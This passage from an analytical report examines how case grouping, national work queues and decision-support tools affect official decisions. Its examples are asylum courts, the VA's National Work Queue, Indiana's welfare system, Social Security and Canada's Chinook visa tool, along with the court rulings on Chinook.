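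The real effect could be larger or smaller than in these examples. Asylum judges decided about two asylum cases a day, usually after hearings of several hours, while an official working from short summaries might decide dozens. The effect was stronger between cases on the same day, so a fast queue might increase it. Detailed rules could reduce it by making more cases obvious, and an official who knows that a group of cases is strong may expect a run of approvals. Asylum judges showed almost no effect for the kinds of applicant they nearly always accepted or rejected. Chen and colleagues excluded the cases that most resemble a batch, those a judge heard together in a single session, because they could not tell which came first.

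### Balancing scores within a day

An official might also be influenced by earlier cases as a group, regardless of which came last. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, studied 9,323 interviews that 31 interviewers held with applicants to an American business school. The interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5. They interviewed hundreds of people a year, so the few they saw on a particular day should have had almost no effect on their standard.

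Simonsohn and Gino found that business school applicants tended to score lower if their interviewer had given high scores earlier that day. When the average of the earlier scores was higher by a typical amount, 0.75 points, the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT to make up the difference. They call this narrow bracketing, in which people judge a small set of cases in isolation and try to make it resemble the whole population.

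Further checks support the interpretation that interviewers were balancing their scores within each day. Applicants' test scores and work experience did not fall after a run of highly rated interviews, so the schedule was probably not placing weaker people after stronger ones. Earlier interviews also had no clear effect on ratings of specific qualities such as communication, which should have dropped if an eloquent applicant had made the next one seem inarticulate. The influence of earlier interviews on the overall score grew as the day went on, which fits with interviewers having fewer chances left to balance their scores.

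The data call for caution because they reached Simonsohn through Gino, who has been accused of data fraud and whose tenure Harvard has since revoked (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). Gino is suing the university, and Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, gave December 2026 as the trial date if the case gets that far. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators describe the origins of their data, Simonsohn wrote in 2023 that he believed these records were genuine. He had examined the files' timestamps and confirmed that many of the named applicants had attended the school, but the admissions office no longer had the originals. The asylum study offers some support from separate data, though it tested the order of decisions rather than a daily average.

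A batch could provide the same kind of frame as a day. Dorn's group contains 41 claims, and the screen might show Marsh how many she has left. If she normally approves about 40%, she may expect to approve 16 or 17 and become stricter once she has. The error could be worse than in the interviews. A day's applicants are roughly a random selection, so their average quality is usually close to normal, but a clustering program creates groups that differ from the general population. A group of 41 might contain 30 claims that deserve approval. Marsh could instead learn that each type of claim has its own approval rate. She would then stop pushing every group towards the same rate, but she might be more likely to treat Dorn's claim as a typical back case.

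### Comparing people side by side

Comparing people side by side can also direct attention to the facts that matter. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested this in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2012) with American college students, 554 of whom played employers. Others had already completed two rounds of either a maths task or a word-search puzzle. Each employer saw a candidate's gender and first-round score, then either chose that candidate or took someone at random from the pool. Employers earned a dollar for every correct answer their worker had given in the second round, which gave them good reason to pick the best performer.

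Some employers saw one candidate, and others saw a man and a woman together. Every candidate had scored 9 or 10, and the average for the pool was 10. Gender did not predict performance in the second round, but it strongly affected the choices of employers who saw a single candidate. In the maths task, 65% of those shown a man who had scored 9 chose him, while 44% of those shown a woman who had scored 10 chose her. When employers saw these two together, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man. Across both tasks, 51% of employers who saw one candidate picked the weaker performer, compared with 8% of those who saw two.

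Part of this drop comes from the study's design. An employer who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, and in every pair one candidate had scored higher. If employers had chosen at random, the share choosing a particular candidate would have fallen from a half to a third, which is still far above 8%.

Bohnet and colleagues suggest two reasons why comparing candidates might help. A score of 9 is hard to interpret alone, so people fall back on a stereotype, but when they see it beside a 10 they can tell it is the lower score. A second candidate also provides new information. For example, seeing a woman outscore a man at maths may lead an employer to revise a mistaken belief about women in general.

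The same thing could happen with benefit claims. If Marsh saw Dorn's record beside that of Costa, who is the same age and has the same injury, Dorn's depression might stand out as the main difference between them. The display would have to include the depression and show both records at the same time, whereas the Appeals Council trial only placed similar files next to each other in a queue.

The comparison with hiring is limited because an employer with one vacancy has to choose the better candidate, while Marsh has to decide whether each person meets a legal test. Dorn and Costa could both qualify, or neither could. If Costa's injury is more severe, seeing them together could make Dorn look fit for work when under the rules he is not. Side-by-side comparison is therefore safer for finding relevant differences than for ranking claimants.

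### How predictable decisions are without grouping

Asylum decisions also provide a baseline for evaluating grouped work. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tried to predict asylum outcomes from information available when a case opened, before the judge had heard any evidence. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 482,000 records and tested it on another 120,500.

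Judges had granted asylum in 35% of the cases, so always guessing denial would have been right 65% of the time. The model was 71% accurate using only the judge's identity, and 76% accurate using the applicant's nationality as well. Adding further details, such as the hearing location, the type of case and whether the applicant had a lawyer, raised its accuracy to 82%. The paper's abstract reports 80% accuracy using the judge and nationality alone, but its detailed results give 76%.

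A few facts about the case and the judge predicted most outcomes, even though no bulk tool was involved. Dunn and colleagues also found that the more predictable judges tended to hold fewer hearing sessions before deciding. This could mean these judges had made up their minds early.

The study does not prove that the judges had made up their minds before hearing the cases. Nationality can be a good legal reason for predicting success, because persecution is much more common in some countries than in others. A judge may listen carefully to every applicant and still reach the result that the model predicted. Some of the predictability comes from high refusal rates, since always predicting refusal is right 95% of the time for a judge who refuses 95% of applicants. The court's database may also lack the facts that decided the harder cases.

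Differences between judges are more troubling, because random assignment gave judges in the same court broadly similar applicants. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which two New York judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases, while three others granted it in more than 80% over the same four years. Dunn and colleagues used the same court records as Chen and colleagues, and Daniel Chen worked on both papers, so the papers are not independent evidence about the courts, though they describe different problems. Judges who refuse almost everyone are easy to predict, but the previous case can rarely change their decisions. The effect of case order appears mainly among judges whose decisions are less one-sided.

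An agency that introduced clustering could use the same method to check whether age, main impairment and the official's identity predicted outcomes more accurately after the change than before. More accurate predictions might mean that officials had stopped noticing individual circumstances, or that they had begun to apply the rules more consistently. Reviewers would need to reread a sample of the complete files to tell which.

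## Automatic distribution of work and case ownership

Marsh handles only one stage of Dorn's claim, however her agency groups and orders its claims. A shared queue sends her the medical question and sends the other stages to colleagues. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has distributed disability claims this way nationwide since 2016, and Congress has heard years of testimony about the results. Most of that testimony comes from people with a stake in the system, including the managers who run it and the union whose members work in it. VA's inspector general, an independent auditor, has examined parts of the system.

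### How the National Work Queue works

VA used to send most claims to the regional office in the veteran's home state. When an office fell behind, managers shipped some of its paper files to another, a practice they called brokering. Once the files were electronic, VA could move them overnight. It introduced the National Work Queue at some offices in March 2016 and at the rest that May.

Willie Clark, the VA manager in charge of field operations, explained the system to a House subcommittee in June 2024. His statement appears in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining Shortcomings with VA's National Work Queue Veterans Benefits Claims Management System* (2026). The process has four main steps:

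1. Each night, a program ranks the waiting claims by age and priority. The oldest usually come first, but claims from veterans who are terminally ill or in financial hardship can move ahead of them.
2. The program matches the ranked claims to each office's capacity, which depends on how many employees it has and how experienced they are. Each office should have about three and a half days' work.
3. Local rules or a supervisor assign each claim to an employee, who does whatever the claim needs at that stage, such as ordering a medical examination.
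4. The queue recalls the claim while VA waits for the evidence, then ranks it again and sends it out for the next stage. It favours the office that had the claim last, but only if that office has room.

One employee gathers the evidence, a rating specialist decides whether military service caused the disability and how severe it is, and others prepare and authorise the payment. By 2024 the queue was recalling and sending out more than 130,000 claims a day. That total includes claims that were moved without being decided, and VA considered it a record to complete more than 10,000 in a day.

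Clark described a Minnesota veteran in his late seventies who filed a claim for a malignant condition. The Houston office registered the claim and the queue sent it to Milwaukee, where an employee ordered examinations that evening. When later evidence showed that the veteran was dying, the queue's rules returned the claim to Milwaukee for urgent action. The office awarded full compensation the next day, 34 days into the claim. The queue worked well for him even though he had no single caseworker.

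### What VA gave up

Under the old system, too, more than one official handled each veteran's claim. Ronald Burke, who ran the queue in its first year, told a congressional hearing in February 2017 that a claim normally needs five or six "touches" in any system (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Exploring National Work Queue's Impact on Claims Processing*, 2018). The queue mainly ended ownership by an office. When one office handled a claim, a rating specialist could walk over to the colleague who had gathered the evidence and ask about a gap in it.

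Burke said that about 30 to 35% of the work at each stage went to the veteran's home office. If a claim had a one-in-three chance of going there at each of five stages, independently of the other stages, only 0.4% of claims would stay with the home office throughout. VA planned to raise the share to around 55%, which would increase that figure to 5%. The true figures were probably higher, because some claims return to the same office instead of being assigned independently at each stage. A home office can still do more than half the work at each stage and handle few claims from start to finish.

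Veterans' organisations noticed the change because their representatives work inside VA's offices. The Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW) had 48 hours to check each draft decision for its clients, and it found errors in about one in ten. After 2016, its representatives lost track of claims that moved to other offices. In one case, an office where the VFW had no representative finalised a decision that omitted one of the veteran's conditions, and correcting this took another eight months. The VFW still told the 2017 hearing that it supported the queue.

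VA had good reason to replace office ownership of cases with a national queue, because office ownership made a veteran's wait depend on where he lived. According to VA's managers, average decision times in 2015 ranged from 106 days at some offices to more than 213 at others. Herman Breuer, who spoke for county veterans' officers at the 2024 hearing, recalled that transferring a paper file had added at least 30 days. He had welcomed the queue, though other advocates feared losing the "personal touch" of knowing the right people in their local office.

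### Whether the queue shortened waits

Managers credit the queue with making service faster and more consistent across offices, and the evidence for consistency is stronger. Clark testified that claims had once waited an average of 123 days for evidence-gathering to begin at one office and 15 days at another. By 2024 the gap had shrunk from 108 days to about 5. A system that sends work wherever there is room should narrow such a gap, whereas extra staff could have done so only if VA had concentrated them in the slowest offices.

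Any effect on speed is harder to attribute to automatic distribution because so much else changed. VA usually measures speed by the backlog, the number of claims that have waited more than 125 days.

| Period | Change in waiting | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 to May 2016 | Backlog fell from 611,000 to 76,000 | VA adopted electronic files; the queue was not yet in full use |
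| May 2016 to February 2017 | Backlog rose to about 100,000 | The queue was in full use; more veterans applied |
| January to May 2024 | Backlog fell from 423,000 to 278,000 | The queue continued; VA added staff and required overtime |
| Fiscal 2024 to April 2026 | Average completion time fell from 152 to 81 days | The queue continued, along with hiring, overtime and automation |

The backlog fell most before the queue was fully running, and then it grew. Managers explained in 2017 that more claims were arriving and that they had stopped concentrating on the backlog at the expense of appeals and telephone calls. Some stages did get quicker. For example, the wait for a rating decision dropped from about 29 days to 16.

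In 2024 Clark said that VA could not have handled its workload without the queue, and that VA had completed 28.6% more claims than at the same point a year earlier. He also said it had 59.3% more claims processors than in 2021. With that much hiring, output would probably have risen under any method of distribution, although VA expects new staff to keep improving for two years. Output per employee cannot be calculated from the two percentages because they have different starting dates.

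The most recent figures come from *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, a statement that Ryan Gallucci, the VFW's Washington director, sent to Congress in April 2026. It reports that the backlog had fallen below 100,000 and that the average claim took 152 days in fiscal 2024, 121 in 2025 and 81 so far in 2026. The queue was already eight years old in fiscal 2024, so its existence cannot explain the improvement, though changes to its rules may have helped. Gallucci lists the queue alongside automated intake, hiring and mandatory overtime, and does not estimate how much each contributed.

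He also warns that the quality of decisions has declined, which leads to more reviews and appeals. A veteran who gets a wrong decision after 81 days and has to appeal may wait longer in total than one who gets a correct decision after 152 days.

### Repeated work and lost feedback

Each new person who opens a claim has to read it. At the 2024 hearing, Representative Chris Pappas said VA employees had repeatedly told him that they were redoing work that colleagues elsewhere had finished. Kenneth Smith, the manager responsible for the queue, replied that he was unaware of any duplicate work and would need to see examples.

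Other witnesses suggested why it might happen. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, had reported in 2017 that offices differed in how much evidence they expected, so a rating specialist in one office might send back a claim that another office considered ready. James Swartz, who represented VA employees in Cleveland for the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), added that employees answer for errors made before a claim reached them, which gives a careful employee good reason to check everything again.

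VA has a partial count of the repeated work. Thomas Murphy, then acting head of its benefits administration, told the 2017 hearing that the queue let VA measure rework for the first time. Employees had returned about 6,500 claims to an earlier stage for correction so far that fiscal year. This figure excludes work that employees redid without sending the claim back. VA calls a return for a preventable mistake an "avoidable deferral", and Smith confirmed in 2024 that VA has avoidable deferral figures for individual employees.

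Employees are also supposed to learn from deferrals, and the critics have a stronger case on this point. Suppose Marsh's agency used VA's rules. A colleague in Ohio forgets to request Dorn's psychiatric records, and another in Texas later orders a back examination. When Marsh notices that the records are missing, the system returns the claim to Texas. The colleague in Ohio never hears about the mistake and may repeat it in later claims.

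Morgan Luttrell, who chaired the hearing, raised this problem with the managers. They replied that quality reviewers check a sample of every employee's work and that common errors inform training. But Clark conceded part of the point in a written statement. An internal review team had found that the software returned claims to whoever touched them last, which could be a supervisor or a quality reviewer. VA planned to route them instead to the last person who had done processing work, a change due to be completed in fiscal 2025. In the example, the claim would still go to Texas.

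An official who never learns of an error cannot correct the habit behind it. Officials who own their cases learn of their errors almost automatically, because they still have the file. When a queue distributes the work, officials get this feedback only if the system records who did each task and notifies that person of any error.

### Claims that the queue handled badly

Some claims did not enter the queue automatically. VA pays a benefit to the children of certain deceased veterans, and it should continue past a child's eighteenth birthday until the child finishes high school. Ashlynne Haycock-Lohmann of the Tragedy Assistance Program for Survivors (TAPS), which supports bereaved military families, testified that staff had to find the forms for extending payment and add them to the queue by hand.

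TAPS described a student who applied in September 2019, soon after turning 18. VA requested one form after another and told him several times that nothing had happened. He gave up after a second denial in early 2021. VA paid him in December 2023, after TAPS took the case to the head of the benefits administration. Smith said his team was now finding about 40 such forms a week and had processed more than 600. He attributed the underlying delay to policy on signatures, not to the queue. Haycock-Lohmann said the pension staff had blamed field operations, which had blamed policy. Under case ownership, one official would at least have had to answer the student's calls.

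Before 2016, special teams in each VA office handled claims based on military sexual trauma. The queue then spread these claims among general staff, and in 2018 the inspector general found that many of these employees lacked the experience to process them, according to the passage that AFGE quotes. VA later trained staff at eight offices and then consolidated the work in San Juan, Puerto Rico, but had too few specialists for it. Luttrell said that about 20,000 of these claims were waiting at the time of the consolidation in October 2023, and more than 26,000 by the following June.

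The queue could send San Juan only as many claims as its staff could handle, so the rest waited. Claims were also hard to label because, Clark explained, many veterans first claim for a mental health condition and an examiner identifies the trauma only later. In April 2024 VA began using staff in Roanoke, Virginia, as well, and Clark said at the hearing that the number of claims waiting had started to fall.

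According to Pappas, the inspector general's May 2024 report identified a different group, more than 10,000 herbicide-related claims that were ready for a decision but stuck in the queue. VA acknowledged that the ranking rules had been wrong and said it had corrected them. But it attributed the delay to managers, who had reserved only a fixed share of the workforce for these claims, 20% according to Clark's statement and 25% according to Smith. Rating specialists could not have learned of this limit from an individual file. As with the Dutch systems that Bovens and Zouridis described, much of the power lay with the people who set the rules, in this case a central team of 28 and the managers above them.

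### What the union asked for

Swartz had worked in VA's benefits offices for 23 years, including as a rating specialist. When asked for his top priority, he told the subcommittee that each claim should stay in one regional office until it was finished. "I would rather be responsible for my own errors," he said. He also said that employees who knew each other could settle questions quickly, and that managers could return mistakes to the people who had made them.

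AFGE asked for an office to own each claim, and for a rule that returns claims to earlier handlers when they are available. It did not ask for one official to do every stage, and it did not object to moving claims to offices with spare capacity. Its written statement accepts that this was the queue's original purpose and that the queue achieved it.

The statement also describes a loss of control over the working day. The queue takes back claims that an employee has not dealt with in time, and employees can see the day a claim arrived but not how long they have left. Some run out of work and have to ask supervisors for more, despite the backlog. Managers testified that every office receives enough work. Both accounts could be true, because an office can have plenty of claims while some employees have none at the stage they handle. VA's internal review proposed letting staff pull in work during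 the day, which suggests the complaint had some basis.

AFGE also objects to the targets. In its example, a claim has ten stages of up to five days each. A claim that takes all 50 days counts as on time, while one that takes three days at nine stages and six at the other counts as late. The second claim would take 33 days, though the union's statement says 36. This criticism concerns what VA measures, and VA could change its targets without changing the queue.

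AFGE's earlier *Statement for the Record* (2021) bears more directly on the power to decide. It says that employees might receive little or no credit for hours spent finding that a claim was not ready, which encouraged them to advance or deny claims too early. They could still lawfully wait for more evidence, but doing so might hurt their performance rating.

AFGE's *Statement for the Record* (2025) repeats most of the 2024 text, often word for word. This shows that the union's position had not changed, but it is weaker evidence that the queue had stayed the same. In one new argument, AFGE questions the point of VA's order that employees return to their offices if they must still "work anonymously with one another from across the country".

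AFGE wants more specialised centres for complex claims and a separate track for simple ones, where new employees could learn. It warns that people who handle only sexual trauma claims may develop "compassion fatigue", so it wants them to have other work too. Specialisation can conflict with local ownership, because a trauma claim from Cleveland has to go elsewhere to reach a specialist, although one centre could then keep it to the end. Gallucci is more sceptical of specialisation, arguing that specialist teams do little to build expertise across the workforce and can create bottlenecks, as happened with the trauma claims.

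The union's latest complaints mostly concern software other than the queue. AFGE's *Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted in July, says that private medical records spend 15 to 30 days in automated review before an employee sees them, and that the software sometimes marks claims as ready when they are not. Employees may then blame "the system" for delays that the queue did not cause.

These statements are based on what members told their union, which has an interest in easier targets, and include no survey data. The nearest thing to testimony about alienation is second-hand and comes from the American Legion, which visited ten offices and told the 2017 hearing that VA staff commonly complained of having no ownership of local claims. One senior employee found it disheartening when a colleague did most of the work on a claim and another office received the credit. The Legion also met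 employees who welcomed the queue.

### Indiana's task-based welfare system

Indiana broke up casework more thoroughly. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise how people applied for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, describes the results in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Previously, each local caseworker had been responsible for a set of families. Under the new system, many caseworkers moved to a private contractor and worked through tasks from a computerised queue. Applicants rang a call centre and spoke to a different person each time, and no worker oversaw a case from beginning to end.

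Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54% more than in the previous three years. A missing document could lead to a denial for "failure to cooperate", even if the applicant had sent it and someone else had lost it. Caseworkers who had helped people sort out such problems no longer had cases of their own. One former caseworker compared the new work to work in a private call centre. This is more direct evidence of alienation than anything in the VA hearings, but it comes from interviews, not a representative sample.

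Indiana's governor cancelled the IBM contract in October 2009, when the system covered 59 of the state's 92 counties, and the state and IBM sued each other. A trial judge ruled largely for IBM in 2012 but blamed both sides. In *State v. IBM* (2016), the Indiana Supreme Court held that IBM had materially breached the contract. The courts were deciding whether IBM had fulfilled the contract, so they did not isolate the effect of dividing cases into tasks. Indiana had also outsourced jobs and centralised its documents, and a recession and floods increased the number of applications.

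The state's replacement, known as the hybrid system, kept much of the technology but brought back local teams and more face-to-face contact. It did not fully return to individual caseloads. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a disabled applicant was entitled to reasonable help in applying, but not necessarily to a caseworker.

VA's queue differs from Indiana's system in ways that probably matter. It is designed to return claims to the office that last had them, and many veterans have a representative who follows the claim throughout. Indiana applicants whose papers went missing often had no such representative.

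### Social Security's national workflows

The Social Security Administration is now moving toward national distribution of work, as VA has. BenefitsPRO's *Social Security to roll out nationwide claims system* (2026) reported in January that the agency would launch a national appointment calendar and a national workload system on March 7. Employees used to local claims would work from a nationwide inventory. One of them, quoted in *Social Security Planning To Nationalize Claims Taking* (2026), said that an applicant in California might speak to a representative in Maine. Staff expected more complicated work and more overpayments, which the agency would have to recover. Nancy Altman, an advocate for beneficiaries, said the plan seemed "designed to fail". These were predictions made before anyone had used the system.

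The agency missed the March date and then paused an April 13 launch to run a pilot instead, according to FedManager's *SSA Again Delays Rollout of National Case Management and Scheduling Systems*. Internal emails quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security delays launch of new nationwide caseload system* (2026) mention concern about how the change would look to people who expect access to their local office.

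The pilot began in Nevada and Tennessee. The first staff instruction, the Social Security Administration's *Workload Management*, covers telephone appointments for initial claims. The agency expanded the rollout in August and, according to *Social Security Updates Workload Management and Disability Processing Instructions* (2026), added more states in October. It still calls the rollout limited.

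In a separate change, a federal unit now takes on medical reviews for people across the country who already receive disability benefits, so that state agencies can concentrate on new claims, according to MyChesCo's *Disability Benefit Reviews Shift to Federal Processing*. The Social Security Administration's field offices and processing centres still handle reviews that need no medical expertise.

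In *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the agency says that initial disability claims took 40 days (17%) less than in fiscal 2024. The national workload system can explain little of this, because its pilot began in two states less than six months before fiscal 2026 ended. The backlog had also fallen from 1.26 million claims in June 2024 to about 831,000 by February 2026, before the pilot began.

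Staffing changes make the effect on employees equally hard to isolate. The agency lost about 7,500 people, or 13% of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026. It also moved thousands of others into new roles, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute (*Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*). Employees affected by a further round of reassignments were worried about morale, Federal News Network reported in December (*Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments*, 2026). An employee moved to a telephone centre against her wishes may well feel powerless, whether or not her cases come from a national queue.

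## Condensed files and ready-made reasons

An official still has to read each claim, whichever office the national queue sends it to. Helen Marsh reads Dorn's on a single screen that also shows a suggested finding and a ready-made refusal letter. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that decides visa applications, has used a similar tool since March 2018. The tool, a spreadsheet named Chinook, shows officers a shortened version of each file and helps them write refusals. Lawsuits have made many of its details public. In Britain, the Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews and has published an evaluation of its pilots.

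### One application in Chinook

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, ran a production workshop until the COVID-19 pandemic stopped it. A Canadian university accepted her for a master's degree in management. She applied for a study permit and explained in her study plan how the degree would help her build a profitable workshop. An officer refused the permit. She challenged the refusal in the Federal Court, whose decision, *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), describes the tool in some detail.

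IRCC stores applications in its Global Case Management System (GCMS). Officers abroad had to wait for its pages to load, while overseas applications for study permits more than tripled between 2011 and 2019. *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports, from documents in an earlier lawsuit, that a group of officers and technical staff responded by writing a program in Microsoft Excel. The program extracts facts such as age, gender, marital status, citizenship and purpose of visit, and lists many applicants in one spreadsheet. An assistant can add a short summary of each applicant's finances and travel history for the officer who will decide.

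Chinook can also show warnings to that officer. Colleagues submit risk indicators, which flag a trend or a particular concern, and keywords. Some keywords help the applicant by marking a wedding or a conference that calls for faster processing. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), the department keeps the keywords linked to investigations and risk profiles secret because publishing them could encourage fraud. It does not track the use of indicators and keywords globally, so it would probably struggle to tell whether officers refuse flagged applicants unusually often. Mehrara's file had no indicator, and the field read "N/A".

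The officer reads the columns in one part of the program and decides in another, and can open the full documents in GCMS at any time. If the officer refuses an application, a window appears with a multiple-choice list of grounds. A "notes generator" turns the chosen grounds into suggested text, which the officer can edit or ignore. In Mehrara's case, the officer doubted that Mehrara would leave Canada after her studies. The reasons given were that bringing her child would weaken her ties to Iran, though her husband was staying there, and that the degree did not follow logically from her career.

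Finally, the officer copies the reasons and any flags into GCMS, the official record. The officer's working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note", are not copied. IRCC has told officers to delete the spreadsheets every day.

These steps leave the decision with the officer but affect which facts the officer sees without effort. Age and marital status have their own columns, but the argument in a study plan runs to several paragraphs and would be hard to fit into a cell.

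### The separate triage model

IRCC insists that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence or decision-making algorithm, but it does use predictive software elsewhere. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, describe a separate model that sorts overseas applications for temporary resident visas by level of risk, which affects how IRCC processes them. IRCC says that it reviews its analytics systems for consistency with Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and that they operate independently of Chinook. The triage model and Chinook raise different concerns, though public criticism often conflates them. The model can affect an application before an officer looks at it, whereas Chinook affects what an officer sees while deciding.

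The separation is less clear for risk indicators. IRCC says that experienced officers identify them and that Chinook does not create them. But in Mehrara's case, the immigration lawyer William Tao gave evidence about another program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which scans incoming applications for patterns that algorithms have found in past cases of misrepresentation and other problems. A risk assessment officer reviews the results, and approved indicators can end up in Chinook. Justice Michael Battista accepted that this could raise concerns about bias, although there was also evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias check between the two programs. A visa officer may therefore see a warning that began with an algorithm and was approved by a colleague, and may have no way of knowing its origin.

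### Whether officers read less

IRCC tested Chinook in a sample study of its overseas offices in December 2020 and reported an efficiency gain of 18 to 30%. If this means applications per hour, officers spent about 15 to 23% less time on each one. Andie Daponte, an IRCC director who had helped create the tool, put the increase in volume at up to 35%.

IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) attributes the gain to fewer delays from slow systems and a shorter review time per application. It also maintains that the review is no less thorough. Both could be true, because an officer who no longer waits for pages to load can read the same documents in less time. The published summary supports the claim about speed, but it contains no measure of quality, so the only support for the claim about thoroughness is IRCC's own assertion.

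Daponte testified that the deciding officer must review "everything" and make sure they agree with the assistant's notes. But Chinook does not track whether the officer goes back to GCMS and opens the files, and Daponte described no system for managers to check afterwards how an officer had used the tool.

Immigration lawyers suspect that many files go unread. Tao told Balakrishnan that clients were arriving with refusal letters that "just didn't look right", written in stock language that seemed unrelated to their documents. He also objected to a display that separates nationality and age from the person's story. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Steven Meurrens, another immigration lawyer, gave Parliament a similar warning about bulk processing but was careful to call it a suspicion. These accounts are good reason to investigate, but they can't establish how often officers skip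 documents. The lawyers mostly meet people whose applications have failed, and an officer can read a whole file and still send a stock letter.

The refusal rate for study permits rose from 31% in 2016 to 33% in 2017, 34% in 2018, 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. Abigail Ocran's lawyer, who obtained these figures in the earlier lawsuit, thought the cause was obvious. When he asked Daponte whether Chinook explained the rise, Daponte did not answer, on the advice of government counsel.

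The timing fits the lawyer's theory only loosely. Officers had Chinook for most of 2018, when the rate rose by one point, though its use may have taken time to spread through the offices. The pandemic disrupted 2020, and the mix of applicants may have changed as their numbers grew. Chinook was optional, so IRCC could have compared officers who used it with similar officers who did not, but Daponte could not say how many were using it. A better test would give reviewers a sample of finished cases and a log of the documents each officer had opened.

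### What the Federal Court decided

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The judge decides only whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, not whether the applicant deserves a permit. An applicant who wins gets a new decision from a different officer.

Ocran, a Ghanaian who wanted to study business in Calgary, brought the first case in which a judgment named Chinook. Her refusal letter seemed to contradict itself. It treated the maternal uncle who would pay for her studies as too distant a connection, but also gave her family ties in Canada as a reason to think she would stay. Her lawyer took this as a sign that nobody had read the file properly. The court nevertheless found the reasons reasonable and dismissed her case in February 2022. It did not rule on whether the missing spreadsheet made the record incomplete.

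#### Two challenges to the tool itself

Canada refused Majid Haghshenas a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. He argued that software of doubtful reliability had produced the refusal. The officer's notes discussed his business plan in some detail, including its projection of more than $540,000 in first-year profits without any evidence of clients. In *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input to the decision, which IRCC denies. But he held that treating the software as decisive would "elevate process over substance", because an officer had made the decision and it was reasonable.

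Afzal Raja, who planned to open a Pakistani restaurant in Ontario, argued that Chinook was unfair because it let officers handle applications in a fraction of the usual time. In *Raja v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Shirzad Ahmed of the Federal Court dismissed the claim because Raja offered no evidence connecting the tool to any unfairness in his own case. The officer had wrongly written that Raja was not listed as a director of his company, but the judge considered the mistake minor because the documents still did not show what share of the company Raja owned.

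#### Two refusals with stock sentences

Applicants did better when they challenged the officers' reasons. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to take a master's degree in business administration. The officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that Justice Sébastien Grammond thought Chinook had generated. In the Federal Court's *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), he held that such sentences are acceptable if the court can see that the officer considered the facts.

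Safarian won, but mainly because the officer reasoned badly in the parts of the notes that dealt with him individually, rather than because of the template. The officer held it against him that his first degree was in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years, and that his employer promised a promotion without mentioning a pay rise. Grammond found this "devoid of logic", because people often take such a degree after studying something else and working for a while.

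Five days later, Grammond decided *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) in the Federal Court, a case in which the stock text was more clearly at fault. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering for tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management so that she could run a resort on family land in northern Iran. The officer refused her application in three stock sentences, stating that she already had a higher qualification, that the course was redundant and that it cost too much. None of them addressed her change of career or her plan for the resort.

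Grammond inferred that the officer had picked out a few facts, ticked the matching boxes and missed the point of the application. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

He wrote that one sentence might have been enough to explain why the course seemed redundant. To write that sentence, an officer would have had to think about what Khosravi had studied and what she wanted to do. Ready-made text can remove this last chance to notice that a reason doesn't fit. This is an inference about how people work, and nobody has tested it on visa officers, but it helps explain how someone with full authority over a case can still refuse it for a reason that makes no sense.

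Stock reasons can also be adequate. In *Rezvani Gilkolaei v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, Justice Grammond of the Federal Court upheld the refusal of an applicant who had revealed little about her motives or career plans, remarking that the officer could "respond to boilerplate with boilerplate". But the court faulted a stock sentence that showed no engagement with the reasons another applicant, Shaikh, had given for studying in Canada.

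#### Mehrara and the missing material

Mehrara won too. Justice Battista could not see why taking one family member to Canada and leaving another in Iran would weaken her wish to return. The officer also had not explained what was illogical about a workshop owner studying management.

Her lawyers had also asked the court to stop presuming that officers who used Chinook had considered all the evidence. Courts presume this of any official unless the applicant shows otherwise. The lawyers estimated how much time the officer could have spent on the file and argued that the tool had restricted the officer's independent judgment. Battista rejected the estimate, which relied on untested assumptions that the government disputed, and kept the presumption. He reasoned that without it, officials would have to list and analyse every document they received.

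### Why using the tool is not itself a defect

The court's approach follows from the purpose of judicial review. In its 2019 *Vavilov* decision, the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to start from an official's reasons and ask whether they justify the result in light of the facts and the law. The person challenging the decision must show that the reasons don't justify it. Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that a general objection to Chinook will fail, and that an applicant has to tie the tool to a specific error, such as a failure to consider important evidence.

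This helps applicants. Khosravi did not need to prove that the officer had relied on a spreadsheet, because the reasons were inadequate whether the officer had used Chinook, rushed or been careless. Battista added in Mehrara's case that applicants should not find it hard to rebut the presumption when important evidence is at stake. They need only show that the reasons don't mention that evidence.

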